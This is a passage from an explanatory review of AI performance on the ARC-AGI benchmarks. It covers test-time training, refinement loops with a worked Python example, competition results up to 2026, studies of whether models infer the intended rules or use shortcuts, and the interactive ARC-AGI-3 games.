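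Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, came closer to measuring how much of test-time training's success comes from abilities the network already has and how much from new ones. VARC stores its description of each task in a list of 512 numbers, the task embedding. The researchers froze the rest of a trained VARC and adjusted only this list, so the network could only select from what it could already do. It solved 17.2 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, compared with 53.8 per cent for normal test-time training, which updates the whole network. By this measure, about a third of the successes needed only selection. The true share could be higher, because the network may have abilities that adjusting 512 numbers can't reach.

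They then studied composition using tasks that move one coloured cell up to five places horizontally and vertically. When the training moves were all either horizontal or vertical, adjusting the embedding never produced a move in both directions. When training included three moves from every row and column of the table of possible moves, adjusting the embedding produced almost all the missing ones. Selection could therefore fill in missing combinations, but only after the network had practised some. Updating all the weights of a VARC trained on ARC tasks solved every move, though with ten demonstrations per task instead of ARC's usual three.

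The strongest evidence against Ouellette's conclusion comes from *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). In each puzzle, an object's shape, its colour and the presence of a neighbouring object signal different changes. For instance, L-shaped objects might move down, green objects flip, and objects near a grey diagonal grow. Twelve examples show the changes singly and in pairs. The solver must then apply all three at once, in this case to a green L-shaped object near a grey diagonal.

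They tested two language models from the ARChitects' winning 2024 entry, both already fine-tuned on ARC-style puzzles. Without test-time training, the models solved fewer than 1 per cent of these puzzles. After test-time training on the examples, the smaller model (3 billion weights) solved 73.7 per cent and the larger (8 billion) solved 78.2 per cent. The updates helped the models combine changes in ways that the examples never showed.

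These puzzles are easier than ARC in one respect, because their examples show the parts of the rule separately, while an ARC task shows only the finished combination. Mondorf and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on examples from the test set of 8,546 puzzles, so the models may have learned from many puzzles, rather than one, how to combine changes.

A network can also learn to compose before the test. Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with only 5.7 million weights on about 83,000 such puzzles, each with its own assignment of signals to changes. Without any test-time training, it solved 78.3 per cent of the test puzzles, whose three-part combinations were absent from its training. The network needed to see changes combined in pairs. Across four versions of the data it averaged 86.7 per cent, but only 21.0 per cent when the examples showed only single changes.

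Search and test-time training can also work together. Barbadillo (2025), in *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, describes a system by Omni-ARC's developer that writes programs and retrains its network on the programs' outputs. With the same number of attempts, the system did better than search alone, but it had not yet solved any of ARC-AGI-2's private tasks.

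## How did language models come to solve the grid tasks?

Commercial language models came to solve the grid tasks with their weights fixed at test time, after their developers had trained them to reason at length before answering. Programmers then ran these models in refinement loops, which propose a solution to a task, check it against the demonstrations and revise it.

### The o3 result

In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o, answering directly, solved about 5 per cent of the semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-1. On 20 December that year, ARC Prize announced that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had solved 75.7 per cent in a cheaper configuration and 87.5 per cent in a more expensive one.

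In the cheaper configuration, o3-preview attempted each task six times, with a separate chain of reasoning each time. In the expensive configuration, it made 1,024 attempts per task and used about 172 times as much computing power. The cheaper runs cost about $26 per task, so the expensive ones would have cost roughly $4,500 per task, or $450,000 for all 100 tasks. The extra computing cut the failure rate from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent.

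OpenAI had trained the preview model on three quarters of the public training tasks, as the rules allow. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model and scored 53 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting.

### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out its working before it gives an answer. A language model predicts each token (a short piece of text) from all the text before it, so its later predictions can use this working. On the flip-and-recolour task, the model can write down the idea of a half-turn, work out what it would do to the second demonstration, see that the result is wrong and try a flip instead. A model that answers directly has to output the first cell of the grid before doing any of this.

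Developers train this skill by having a model attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, then reinforcing the reasoning that led to correct answers. Nguyen and Trinh did this on a small scale with Qwen3.8-27B, their open reasoning model. They kept only attempts whose final grid matched the known output exactly, removed those that repeated the same reasoning or gave up, and trained the model further on the remaining 1,036.

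Longer reasoning can raise a model's score substantially even when its weights stay the same. Nguyen and Trinh cite the foundation's own tests of the unmodified Qwen3.8-27B on ARC-AGI-2, in which it scored 22.8 per cent at its low effort setting and 42.4 per cent at a very high one, which cost $0.45 per task. However, ARC Prize notes on its leaderboard page that scores typically level off as reasoning time increases.

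### The fall and recovery on ARC-AGI-2

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after the o3 announcement. Language models that answered directly scored zero, and reasoning models scored in single digits. People found the new tasks only slightly harder than the old ones.

The next table shows the recovery on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. For systems that run a language model in a refinement loop, the model's name is in brackets.

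| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | o3-preview, cheaper configuration | about 4% | about $200 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | about 16% | about $2 |
| September 2025 | Eric Pang's system (Grok 4) | 26.0% | about $4 |
| September 2025 | Jeremy Berman's system (Grok 4) | 29.4% | about $30 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
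| December 2025 | Poetiq's system (Gemini 3 Pro) | 54% | about $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, highest effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 |

By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent.

IntuitionLabs points out in its review of GPT-5.2 that Poetiq's result of 5 December 2025 was the first verified score above 50 per cent. Poetiq's refinement loop scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro alone, at 38 times the cost. Less than three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far higher than Poetiq had, with no outside loop and for less than a thirtieth of the price.

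The cost of solving ARC-AGI-1 fell even faster. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent on it at $11.64 per task, nearly 390 times cheaper than the expensive o3-preview run a year before.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 was also well above the human average of 60 per cent. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that the foundation's volunteers attempted an average of 33 test inputs each, from an initial pool of 1,848.

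### One refinement loop, step by step

In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues call the refinement loop the year's defining theme. They include loops that revise a computer program, instructions in English or the weights of a network, so test-time training also counts. With commercial models, the loop most often revises a program. For example, Poetiq's system has the language model write code for a task, runs the code, checks the result, fixes errors and combines several independent runs, according to The Decoder.

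The flip-and-recolour task shows how such a loop works. The system sends the model the demonstrations and the test input as rows of digits and asks for a Python function. Suppose the model proposes this one:

```
def solve(grid):
    turned = [row[::-1] for row in grid[::-1]]
    return [[2 if cell else 0 for cell in row] for row in turned]
```

The second line reverses the order of the rows and the order of the cells in each row, which rotates the grid by 180 degrees. The third line changes every non-zero cell to a 2.

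The system then runs the function on both demonstration inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs, cell by cell. It turns the comparison into an error report:

```
Demonstration 1: correct
Demonstration 2: wrong, 4 of 9 cells differ

expected      got
0 2 2         0 0 0
0 2 0         0 2 0
0 0 0         0 2 2
```

Next, the system sends the model the failed program with this report and prompts it for a correction. The report shows that the colours are right but the shape is upside down, so the fault must be in the vertical part of the turn. The model can fix it by changing `grid[::-1]` to `grid` in the second line, which leaves a left-to-right flip.

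The revised function reproduces both demonstrations. The system runs it on the test input, gets the rows 0 0 2, 0 0 2 and 0 2 2, and submits that grid. If the revision had failed too, the system would have continued the loop with a new report until it found a program that fitted the demonstrations or ran out of time or money.

The loop can still end with a wrong rule, because the rule that changes only the 1s and 3s also passes both demonstrations. Running several loops independently and submitting the two most common answers reduces this risk, much as voting does for networks that write grids directly.

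### Why exact feedback matters

Each ARC task includes the correct outputs for its demonstration inputs, so a computer can check a program against them in a fraction of a second, without error, and as often as the solver's budget allows. Few problems outside mathematics and programming allow this kind of check. A model revising a legal argument or a business plan has to rely on its own judgement or someone else's.

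A reliable check can turn a low success rate into a high one. Suppose a model writes a correct program for a task only 5 per cent of the time. If it writes 60 programs independently, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. Running the programs on the task's demonstrations then rules out the wrong ones, except any that fit by accident. Without this check, a system would have to choose by majority vote, and a correct answer that turned up three times in 60 would lose to any mistake the model made more often.

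This arithmetic fails if the model has no chance of writing the correct program in any of its 60 attempts. This problem limited the early systems that sampled programs. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per task and kept those that reproduced the demonstrations. His system scored about 50 per cent on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, ten times what GPT-4o scored on the semi-private tasks by answering directly, though his system also spent far more on each task.

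Revision improves on plain sampling because each new attempt starts from evidence about the last one. *ARCANA* (2026) presents a system, built for the offline competition, that made an average of 3.7 revisions per task. The value it assigned to its best candidate rose from 0.42 to 0.58, 0.67 and 0.71 over successive rounds, with each gain about half the previous one. The system scored 32.5 per cent with only 48 million weights. It also trains at test time, and its score fell by 7.5 points without that step.

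The check is also useful for training. SOAR, a system whose paper took second prize in 2025, fine-tunes its program-writing model on programs from its own searches. These can include failed programs, because a program that fails one task correctly solves another task whose outputs are the grids it produced. The half-turn program above fails the flip task, but it solves a task with the same inputs and half-turned outputs. Every failed search therefore produces new examples with known solution programs, which ARC does not provide.

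Some loops revise English instructions instead of code. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* cites both versions of Berman's system. The 2024 version wrote Python and scored 53.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. The 2025 version wrote instructions in plain English and scored 79.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. An instruction such as "Remove the stray marks from the drawing" is easy to write in English but hard to code. However, a language model has to carry out the English instructions. When a grid comes out wrong, the instructions may be at fault or the model may have made a mistake in following them, so the feedback is less exact. Berman also switched to a stronger model, Grok 4, at the same time, so the scores do not show how much each change contributed.

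### The 2026 offline competition

No 2025 entry in the offline competition, which provided four L4 processors, came near the 85 per cent target that ARC Prize had set for the Grand Prize. Four teams passed it in 2026.

Yi-Chia Chen came first in the results of 4 December 2026, with 91.25 per cent on the private tasks. That is 109.5 tasks out of 120, the half being partial credit on tasks with more than one test input. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs came second and that the four teams shared a $150,000 bonus. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Participation also grew, from 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition to 8,466 across the two 2026 competitions, one for grids and one for games.

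Neither news report explains how Chen's system works. Faisal attributes the year's gains in general to symbolic reasoning and adaptation at test time. Two other entrants have published papers on how they fitted strong reasoning models within the same hardware limits.

Nguyen and Trinh calculated that Qwen3.8-27B could generate about 490 tokens per second on the four processors, or 21 million in twelve hours. The hidden tasks have about 340 test inputs, which leaves 62,000 tokens for each. That is enough for one long attempt per input but not two, so they started a long first attempt on every input before allowing any second one. The model was rarely right when it reached its limit and had to answer immediately.

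They got further with a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. According to Nguyen and Trinh, the model uses only 6 billion of its 125 billion weights for any one token. This makes it fast, but the processors must still hold all the weights in memory, along with the text of every task in progress.

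Nguyen and Trinh freed memory by deleting the least useful experts, cutting the number per layer from 512 to 384 and then to 296. Together with other savings, this increased the memory for work in progress from 0.55 million to 1.96 million tokens. At 56,000 tokens per task, the system could work on about 35 tasks at a time instead of ten. Accuracy fell when they simply kept the experts that the router used most often. With a tool that let the model check its programs, the system scored 56.67 per cent on the semi-private tasks.

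The system described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) used the same base model and reached 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard, which also uses the semi-private tasks. Several agents work on each task independently. An agent is a copy of the language model that decides when to write files, run programs and read the results. Each agent writes and tests transformation programs in its own workspace. A refiner stage then inspects the agents' solutions and revises the candidate answers. Separate workspaces presumably stop one agent's wrong idea from influencing the others, and make agreement between agents stronger evidence that an answer is correct.

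Much of the paper concerns speed and memory. Frieder gives the model's size as 176 billion weights, more than Nguyen and Trinh do. At the usual 16 bits each, these would fill 352 gigabytes, but the four processors have 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder deleted some experts and stored the rest at three bits per weight, then trained the compressed model to imitate the original. To speed up writing, a small extra network predicts the next few tokens for the large model to check. The server also saves the processed conversation when an agent pauses to run a program, so the model doesn't have to process it all again after every test.

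Frieder also recorded the agents' actions and used the records for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. One of the two selected submissions used the resulting weights, which stayed fixed during the test. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than any single component. The 30-point lead over Nguyen and Trinh partly supports this. Both systems had the same base model and time limit, so the difference must come from what each developer added, but the comparison can't show which additions mattered.

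### Adaptation, knowledge coverage or mass trial

Researchers disagree about what these scores mean. In the December 2024 announcement, Chollet described o3 as a system that could adapt to tasks it had never seen, and argued that giving GPT-4 more computing power would not have achieved this. He guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, guided by some kind of evaluator, but OpenAI had not published o3's design. In its results post a year later, ARC Prize (2025) put AI reasoning systems on a par with the invention of language models.

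Pfister and Jud attribute o3's result to trying known operations on a massive scale. The expensive configuration, which used about 57 million tokens per task, gives this some support. But the cheaper one solved 75.7 per cent of the tasks with about 330,000 tokens each. Writing out a single 10 by 10 grid takes at least 100 tokens, so the cheaper configuration could have tested a few thousand ideas per task at most.

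The offline systems could try even fewer candidates. If a short Python program takes 300 tokens, a model with 62,000 tokens per input could write about 200 programs, with no tokens left for other reasoning. Wind's 2020 program examined up to ten million candidates per task, yet it and the later symbolic solver by Case and Danger solved far fewer ARC-AGI-2 tasks than Nguyen and Trinh's smaller model. The number of trials therefore cannot explain the difference, and the language models must be proposing far better candidates. Pfister and Jud could still be right that the operations were already familiar.

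Chollet and colleagues now emphasise that familiarity. In their 2025 report, they argue that current models' reasoning remains tied to knowledge coverage, meaning how well a model's training covered the domain. On this reading, a reasoning model can recombine what it knows to solve a task it has never seen, but it fails where it lacks the relevant knowledge. A summary of the foundation's analysis, *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), gives two conditions for a refinement loop to succeed. The model must know enough about the domain, and the task must provide verifiable feedback. Grid puzzles always met the second condition, so the rise in scores would come largely from better coverage.

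The sharp fall in scores on ARC-AGI-2 fits this account, but the longer chains of reasoning that its tasks need could also explain it. The recovery is just as hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 Pro appeared nearly nine months after ARC-AGI-2 became public, and Gemini 3.1 Pro eleven months after. In that time developers could have improved their models' general reasoning, trained them on many similar puzzles, or both. Either would raise scores on the hidden tasks, and outside researchers can't tell how much each contributed because AI companies do not publish their training data.

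## Do high scorers infer the intended rules?

ARC scores only the answer grid, and different rules can produce the same grid, so scores alone can't show whether a model found the rule the task's author intended. To find out, researchers have varied the tasks, asked solvers to state their rules, and tested the same rule in several ways. Much of this work comes from Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute.

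### A right answer from the wrong rule

In this invented task, the intended rule is to keep the upper object and delete the lower one. The variant on the right follows the same rule but is not part of the task.

```
Demonstration 1    Demonstration 2    Test               Variant
input    output    input    output    input    output    input    output
0 5 0    0 5 0     7 7 0    7 7 0     0 8 8    0 8 8     0 2 0    0 2 0
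0 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 0    0 0 0
2 2 0    0 0 0     0 0 3    0 0 0     4 0 0    0 0 0     0 6 6    0 0 0
```

Suppose a solver settles on the rule "keep the colour with the highest number". This rule fits both demonstrations and gives the correct test output, because 8 is greater than 4, so the solver earns full credit. On the variant, it wrongly keeps the 6s and deletes the 2s. A person looking at coloured squares would be unlikely to think of this rule, because they would see colours rather than numbers.

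In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 used an unintended rule on one task. The task depended on which colour was out of place, but o3's rule picked out "the largest non-zero colour in the grid". This rule fit both demonstrations because the out-of-place colour happened to have the higher number in each.

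More test inputs don't always expose a shortcut. In another task, about stacked shapes, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding box (the smallest rectangle around it). This often works because the shapes on top hide part of the bottom one, and it would have worked on all of the task's test inputs. It would fail if a hollow frame lay on top of a solid square.

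### Varying the concept

Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, argue that understanding a concept requires being able to use it in varied contexts. They first tested this idea on RAVEN, a computer-generated set of puzzles in which the solver picks the missing panel of a pattern from eight choices. Two neural networks that had scored 73 and 89 per cent on ordinary RAVEN test puzzles scored between 44 and 68 per cent on new puzzles that varied the concepts of sameness and progression.

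Odouard and Mitchell also tested the runner-up program from the 2020 ARC competition. It had solved one public task about top and bottom and another about boundaries, but it solved only four of 14 variations on the first concept and one of 12 on the second. These samples are too small to be more than illustrative.

ConceptARC, the 2023 benchmark by Moskvichev and colleagues, applies the method more widely, with ten hand-made tasks for each of 16 concepts. Each task has three test inputs, for a total of 480. In one of the sameness tasks, the solver keeps only the objects that share a shape. In another, it keeps the lines that share a direction. A third divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they match and only the left half if they don't. A shortcut might solve one of these tasks but is unlikely to solve most of the ten.

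In 2023, people far outscored Wind's program and GPT-4 on these tasks. People's mistakes were often near misses, such as copying an object to the right place but deleting the original.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. People saw coloured pictures while GPT-4 read only text, as *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) points out. Moskvichev and colleagues also excluded 67 of their 482 participants for failing very simple tasks or giving empty explanations, which probably raised the human average. They admitted that a few tasks were ambiguous and a few could be solved by copying the input.

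### Which rules do models state?

By 2025 reasoning models matched people on ConceptARC, at least in text. Beger and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all 480 test inputs, once as digits and once as images, and asked for a rule in words along with each output grid. Team members then sorted the rules by whether they captured the intended idea, fitted the demonstrations in an unintended way, or were wrong. They did the same with the explanations people had written in the 2023 study.

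The table shows the percentage of test inputs on which each model drew the correct grid and stated the intended rule. The models had one attempt at each input and could run Python code. The rule percentages for digits are calculated from Beger and colleagues' published breakdown.

| Model | Correct grid, digits | Intended rule, digits | Correct grid, images | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
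| o3 | 76 | 57 | 29 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 57 | 7 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 46 | 6 | 24 |

People solved 73 per cent of the inputs on their first attempt, slightly fewer than o3 did when given the grids as digits. But o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for 27 per cent of its correct grids. People did so for 7 per cent of theirs, or 9 per cent excluding explanations too unclear to classify.

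If we count only correct grids that came with the intended rule, o3 solved 55 per cent of the inputs and people solved between 54 and 68 per cent, depending on how many of the unclear explanations were right. So o3 loses the small lead it had on accuracy alone, and people may well have been ahead.

Sorting the rules required judgement, though pairs of raters agreed on 85 per cent of a sample. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 inputs, its rule fell into the same group every time for only a little over half of the inputs. The overall percentages were stable, but a model may not repeat a particular shortcut.

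When given the tasks as images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the correct grid, so the score understated their grasp of the rules. Many of the failures came from perception rather than reasoning. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put an object slightly out of place or mixed up the colours. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49 per cent of o3's image tasks and 77 per cent of Gemini's.

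### How far can stated rules be trusted?

A model's stated rule may not describe the process that produced its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule at least matched the grid the model drew, and on digits it did in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. But a model could produce a grid by one method and then state a different rule that fits it equally well. The same doubt applies to people, who wrote their explanations after solving the task.

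People use shortcuts too. About 4 per cent of the classifiable human rules fitted the demonstrations in an unintended way, and the share might be higher if people had to work from digits, though Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They argue that the models' shortcuts undermine the inference from high scores on digits to humanlike abstraction, whatever people would do.

Calling an unintended rule a mistake, when it fits every demonstration, also assumes that the solver should share the author's biases.

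To test whether models depend on the digits, Beger and colleagues replaced each one with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. Over two runs, GPT-5.2's average score on the public evaluation tasks fell from 79 to 65 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and from 23 to 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. They conclude that the model had overfitted to ARC's number code. This fits the earlier evidence that Gemini 3 Deep Think had learned ARC's colours, but language models' training data also contains far more tables of digits than of punctuation marks, so some of the drop could occur without any training on ARC.

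### Ten test inputs for every rule

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new tasks for the same 16 concepts, described in *ConceptARC at Scale*. It builds each task from a layout, a selector that picks out objects, and an action. The layout might be a hollow rectangle with small markers in and around it, the selector "objects inside the rectangle", and the action "turn them green". Changing the selector to "objects above the rectangle" gives a task for a different concept.

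The team generated 100 tasks per concept, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs. Reviewers found faults in 6.2 per cent of the tasks, and the team corrected them. An annotator who did not know the intended concepts named the right one for 97 per cent of the tasks.

Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight openly available language models, solved 63.5 per cent of the test inputs. It scored 83 per cent on finding centres, but only 36 per cent on comparing objects and 33 per cent on counting. It solved at least one test input in 93 per cent of the tasks, but all ten in only 23 per cent.

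If the model had an independent 63.5 per cent chance of solving each input, it would get all ten right in about 1 per cent of tasks. It did so in 23 per cent, which shows that it often found a rule that worked throughout. In another 70 per cent of tasks, it got some inputs right and others wrong. Either a shortcut or mistakes in applying the right rule would produce this pattern, and the scores don't distinguish between them. Faulty tasks explain little of it, because for 69 per cent of the tasks at least one of the models solved each of the ten inputs.

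The same Qwen model scored 87 per cent on the original ConceptARC. Mondorf and colleagues judged their new tasks no harder, so they suspect some models had trained on the old ones. But they did not measure human accuracy on the new tasks, some of which are laid out differently. Qwen's score on counting fell from 91 to 33 per cent, perhaps because the new tasks show the count as stripes drawn over the input grid, whereas the old ones usually had separate bars.

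Too few examples can also prevent a network from finding the general rule. VARC, the image-based network that learns a description of each task, solved 17.6 per cent of the inputs after training from scratch on three examples per task. With 24 examples per task, it solved 77.4 per cent. The share of tasks in which it got all ten inputs right rose from 2 to 58 per cent.

To examine how the models represent tasks, Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the activity inside Qwen3.5-27B just after it had read the demonstrations. They measured how often the activity was more similar for two tasks with the same action than for tasks with different actions. Chance would give 50 per cent. The figure peaked at 73 per cent in the middle layers, and was still nearly 72 per cent when the comparison was limited to tasks that looked alike. For tasks that shared a concept, it was 64.5 per cent at the same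 layer. The model therefore seems to group tasks more by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring or moving, than by ideas such as "inside and outside". They have not shown that the model uses this grouping to solve the tasks.

### Using one rule in five ways

A person who has understood a rule can usually do more with it than fill in one grid. In *PotARCin*, published in September 2026, Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested five other uses of each rule:

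- Definition: write a Python program that carries out the rule. The program has to work on about 300 further examples as well as the original task.
- Classification: judge which of five input-output pairs follow the rule, with no mistakes.
- Generation: make up a new pair that follows the rule.
- Editing: repair a pair that breaks the rule without changing it too much.
- Inversion: work back from an output grid to an input that could have produced it.

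The researchers asked the model each question in a fresh conversation that included the demonstrations. A model passed a task only if it succeeded at all five. They used the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 50 new hand-made tasks called P-ARC, which they place between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty. The table gives the percentage of tasks.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1: correct grid | ARC-AGI-1: all five uses | P-ARC: correct grid | P-ARC: all five uses |
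|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 58 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 38 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84 | 47 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73 | 21 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63 | 39 | 17 | 2 |

Part of the drop occurs because a model must pass five tests instead of one. GPT-5.4 passed the individual tests on ARC-AGI-1 at rates between 74 and 85 per cent. If its successes had been independent, it would have passed all five on 34 per cent of the tasks, but it did so on 47 per cent. To separate the effect of requiring five passes from real gaps in understanding, the researchers took 20 tasks that GPT-5.4 had passed. Running each of the five tests once exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, while running one type of test five times exposed one in 20.2 per cent. The difference nearly disappears (15.0 against 14.4 per cent) without the generation test, so this is weak evidence that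 the five tests reveal different failures.

The program test is the most direct check for shortcuts, because a rule that works only by coincidence will usually fail on some of the 300 extra examples. On P-ARC, Claude Opus 4.6 drew the correct grid for 64 per cent of tasks but wrote a correct program for only 25 per cent. About 85 per cent of all the failed programs on P-ARC ran and gave a wrong grid, so coding errors explain few of the failures. However, a program has to produce hundreds of correct grids to pass, compared with one when the model draws the grid itself, and a model may be able to follow a rule that it can't turn into code.

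Models also contradicted their own correct programs. On the ARC-AGI-1 tasks where a model's program was right, the five models together misjudged 7 per cent of the pairs in the classification test, and 16 per cent of the pairs they made up broke the rule. On P-ARC the figures were 19 and 40 per cent. Some of these contradictions may be ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5.4 passed 185 ARC-AGI-1 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

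Nobody has given people the five tests. Team members solved each P-ARC task before it was accepted, but that shows only that a person can produce the correct output grid.

### Keeping a rule for later

ARC does not test a rule again once the solver has answered. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measures whether a system can retain a rule and use it when the rule returns with a new grid. Its main experiment presents 200 puzzles built from 25 ARC-AGI-1 rules. Each rule appears eight times, in bursts about thirty puzzles apart.

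The system starts with only the input grid and a label for the task. It can ask for up to eight demonstrations and make up to eight wrong guesses, each of which costs one point. A puzzle that it fails to solve costs 16. This is close to the interactive scheme that Chollet sketched in 2019. After the 200 puzzles, the researchers stop the system from learning and test it on new puzzles from the same 25 rules, and on 100 rules it has never met. They compare its costs with those of the same system with its memory wiped before every puzzle:

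```
share saved = (cost without memory − cost with memory) / cost without memory
```

A system that pays eight points per puzzle without memory and two with it saves 75 per cent.

Most of the systems ran in a harness, the software that lets a model run code and save notes between puzzles. Lenton and colleagues compared these systems with two simple alternatives without a harness. One replays the demonstrations the system has already obtained, and the other stores a tested program for each rule.

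| System | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, harness with its own notes | 25% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, replayed demonstrations | 44% | −2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, stored programs | 81% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, harness with instructions to save programs | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, harness with its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, weights trained to imitate GLM | 57% | 29% |

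Only the last figure for new rules is clearly different from zero. GLM had written down a rule in words for every task, but the harness showed it only six notes per puzzle, chosen before the task was known. The right note reached the model on 40 of 154 returns. This was a failure to retrieve rules, so it is weak evidence about whether the model had inferred them. With instructions to write, check and reuse programs, the same model saved almost three times as much.

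Training the weights was the only method that helped with unfamiliar rules. Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new tasks in the harness before training and 47 to 52 afterwards. Part of the gain came from learning to operate the harness, since the untrained model solved 31 tasks without it.

### Older and newer models

The comparison of stated rules covers models from 2025, so its 27 per cent figure for o3 may not apply to the models that now score about 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The image results may not apply to them either. The symbol test used GPT-5.2, from December 2025, at medium effort. Mondorf and colleagues tested only openly available models so that others could repeat their work.

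*PotARCin* included models that were among the strongest in early 2026, but mostly at low reasoning effort. Removing Claude Opus 4.6's thinking budget cut its pass rate for all five uses on ARC-AGI-1 from 38 to 22 per cent, so the same models would probably do better at higher effort. Lenton and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna, the newest model in these studies, in three harnesses. It saved nothing measurable with the harnesses' standard instructions. When told to store programs, it saved 62 to 72 per cent on familiar rules but still nothing measurable on new ones.

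None of these studies examined the rules that Claude Opus 5 or the winners of the 2026 offline competition used to reach their answers. Solvers that submit a program's output would be easier to examine than o3 was, because the program is the rule and researchers could run it on any number of variants.

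## What happened when the test became interactive?

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games whose rules and goal the player has to discover. The best commercial models scored below 1 per cent when the foundation released the games in March 2026. By early September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 per cent, but only 62.7 per cent when the foundation connected it to the games through different software.

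### How the games work

At each turn the player receives the current 64 by 64 grid, sometimes after a short animation, and takes one action. Nothing moves while the player is thinking, so quick reactions don't help. Only moves such as key presses and clicks count as actions, so a model can reason at any length or run code between them without affecting its score.

The games have four-character codes because a descriptive name might give away the aim. In cd82, a new player has to discover that one key rotates a container, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to recreate a pattern shown at the top left.

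The first level of each game is a deliberately easy tutorial. Later levels add new mechanics that the player must combine with earlier ones. In ar25, for example, the player first has to notice that movement is mirrored, and the second level adds a mirror line that the player can move. The designers considered it a mistake for a game to have a single mechanic and only grow in size.

The designers also used random play to check for levels that a player could win by luck. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, random play should not solve a level more than once in 10,000 attempts, though the designers tolerated lucky wins on tutorial levels. Random play wins the first level of a game called ls20 once in 355 attempts.

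There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games, and 55 private games for the offline competition. Unlike the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the hidden games are deliberately out-of-distribution and harder than the public ones, and most of their mechanics don't appear in the public games. A high score on the public games is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will do on the hidden ones.

### What the games test that grid puzzles do not

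The foundation lists four abilities that the games require: exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting a goal, and planning. Grid tasks mostly test model-building.

In a grid task, the author has already chosen the evidence, usually three demonstrations that together determine the rule. In a game, the player has to decide which experiment to try next, and a poor choice may reveal nothing. The goal of a grid task is always to produce the output grid, but a game player has to guess the goal and gets no confirmation until a level ends.

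In the interactive version, a player uses up actions when it tests an idea, whereas a solver of the grid tasks can check a rule against the demonstrations without taking any. The player also needs to remember what it learned in earlier levels, while a grid solver can treat each task separately.

The games still have one feature that helped language models solve the grid tasks. After every action, the solver sees the whole new grid and can compare it, cell by cell, with its prediction. It can use a refinement loop to check and revise its theory of the mechanics, much as it would with a grid task, but it has no comparable check on its theory of the goal.

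### The score

The foundation calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). For level l, let h be the human baseline (the median for people who completed the level) and let a be the number of actions the system used. For a game with n levels, of which the system completes the first k:

```
Level score   S_l = min( 1.15, (h_l / a_l)² )

Game score    E   = min( Σ_{l=1..k} l ,  Σ_{l=1..k} l · S_l ) / Σ_{l=1..n} l
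```

The final score is the average over all games. Suppose that the human baseline for a level is 30 actions:

| Actions used by the system | (30 / actions)² | Level score |
|---|---|---|
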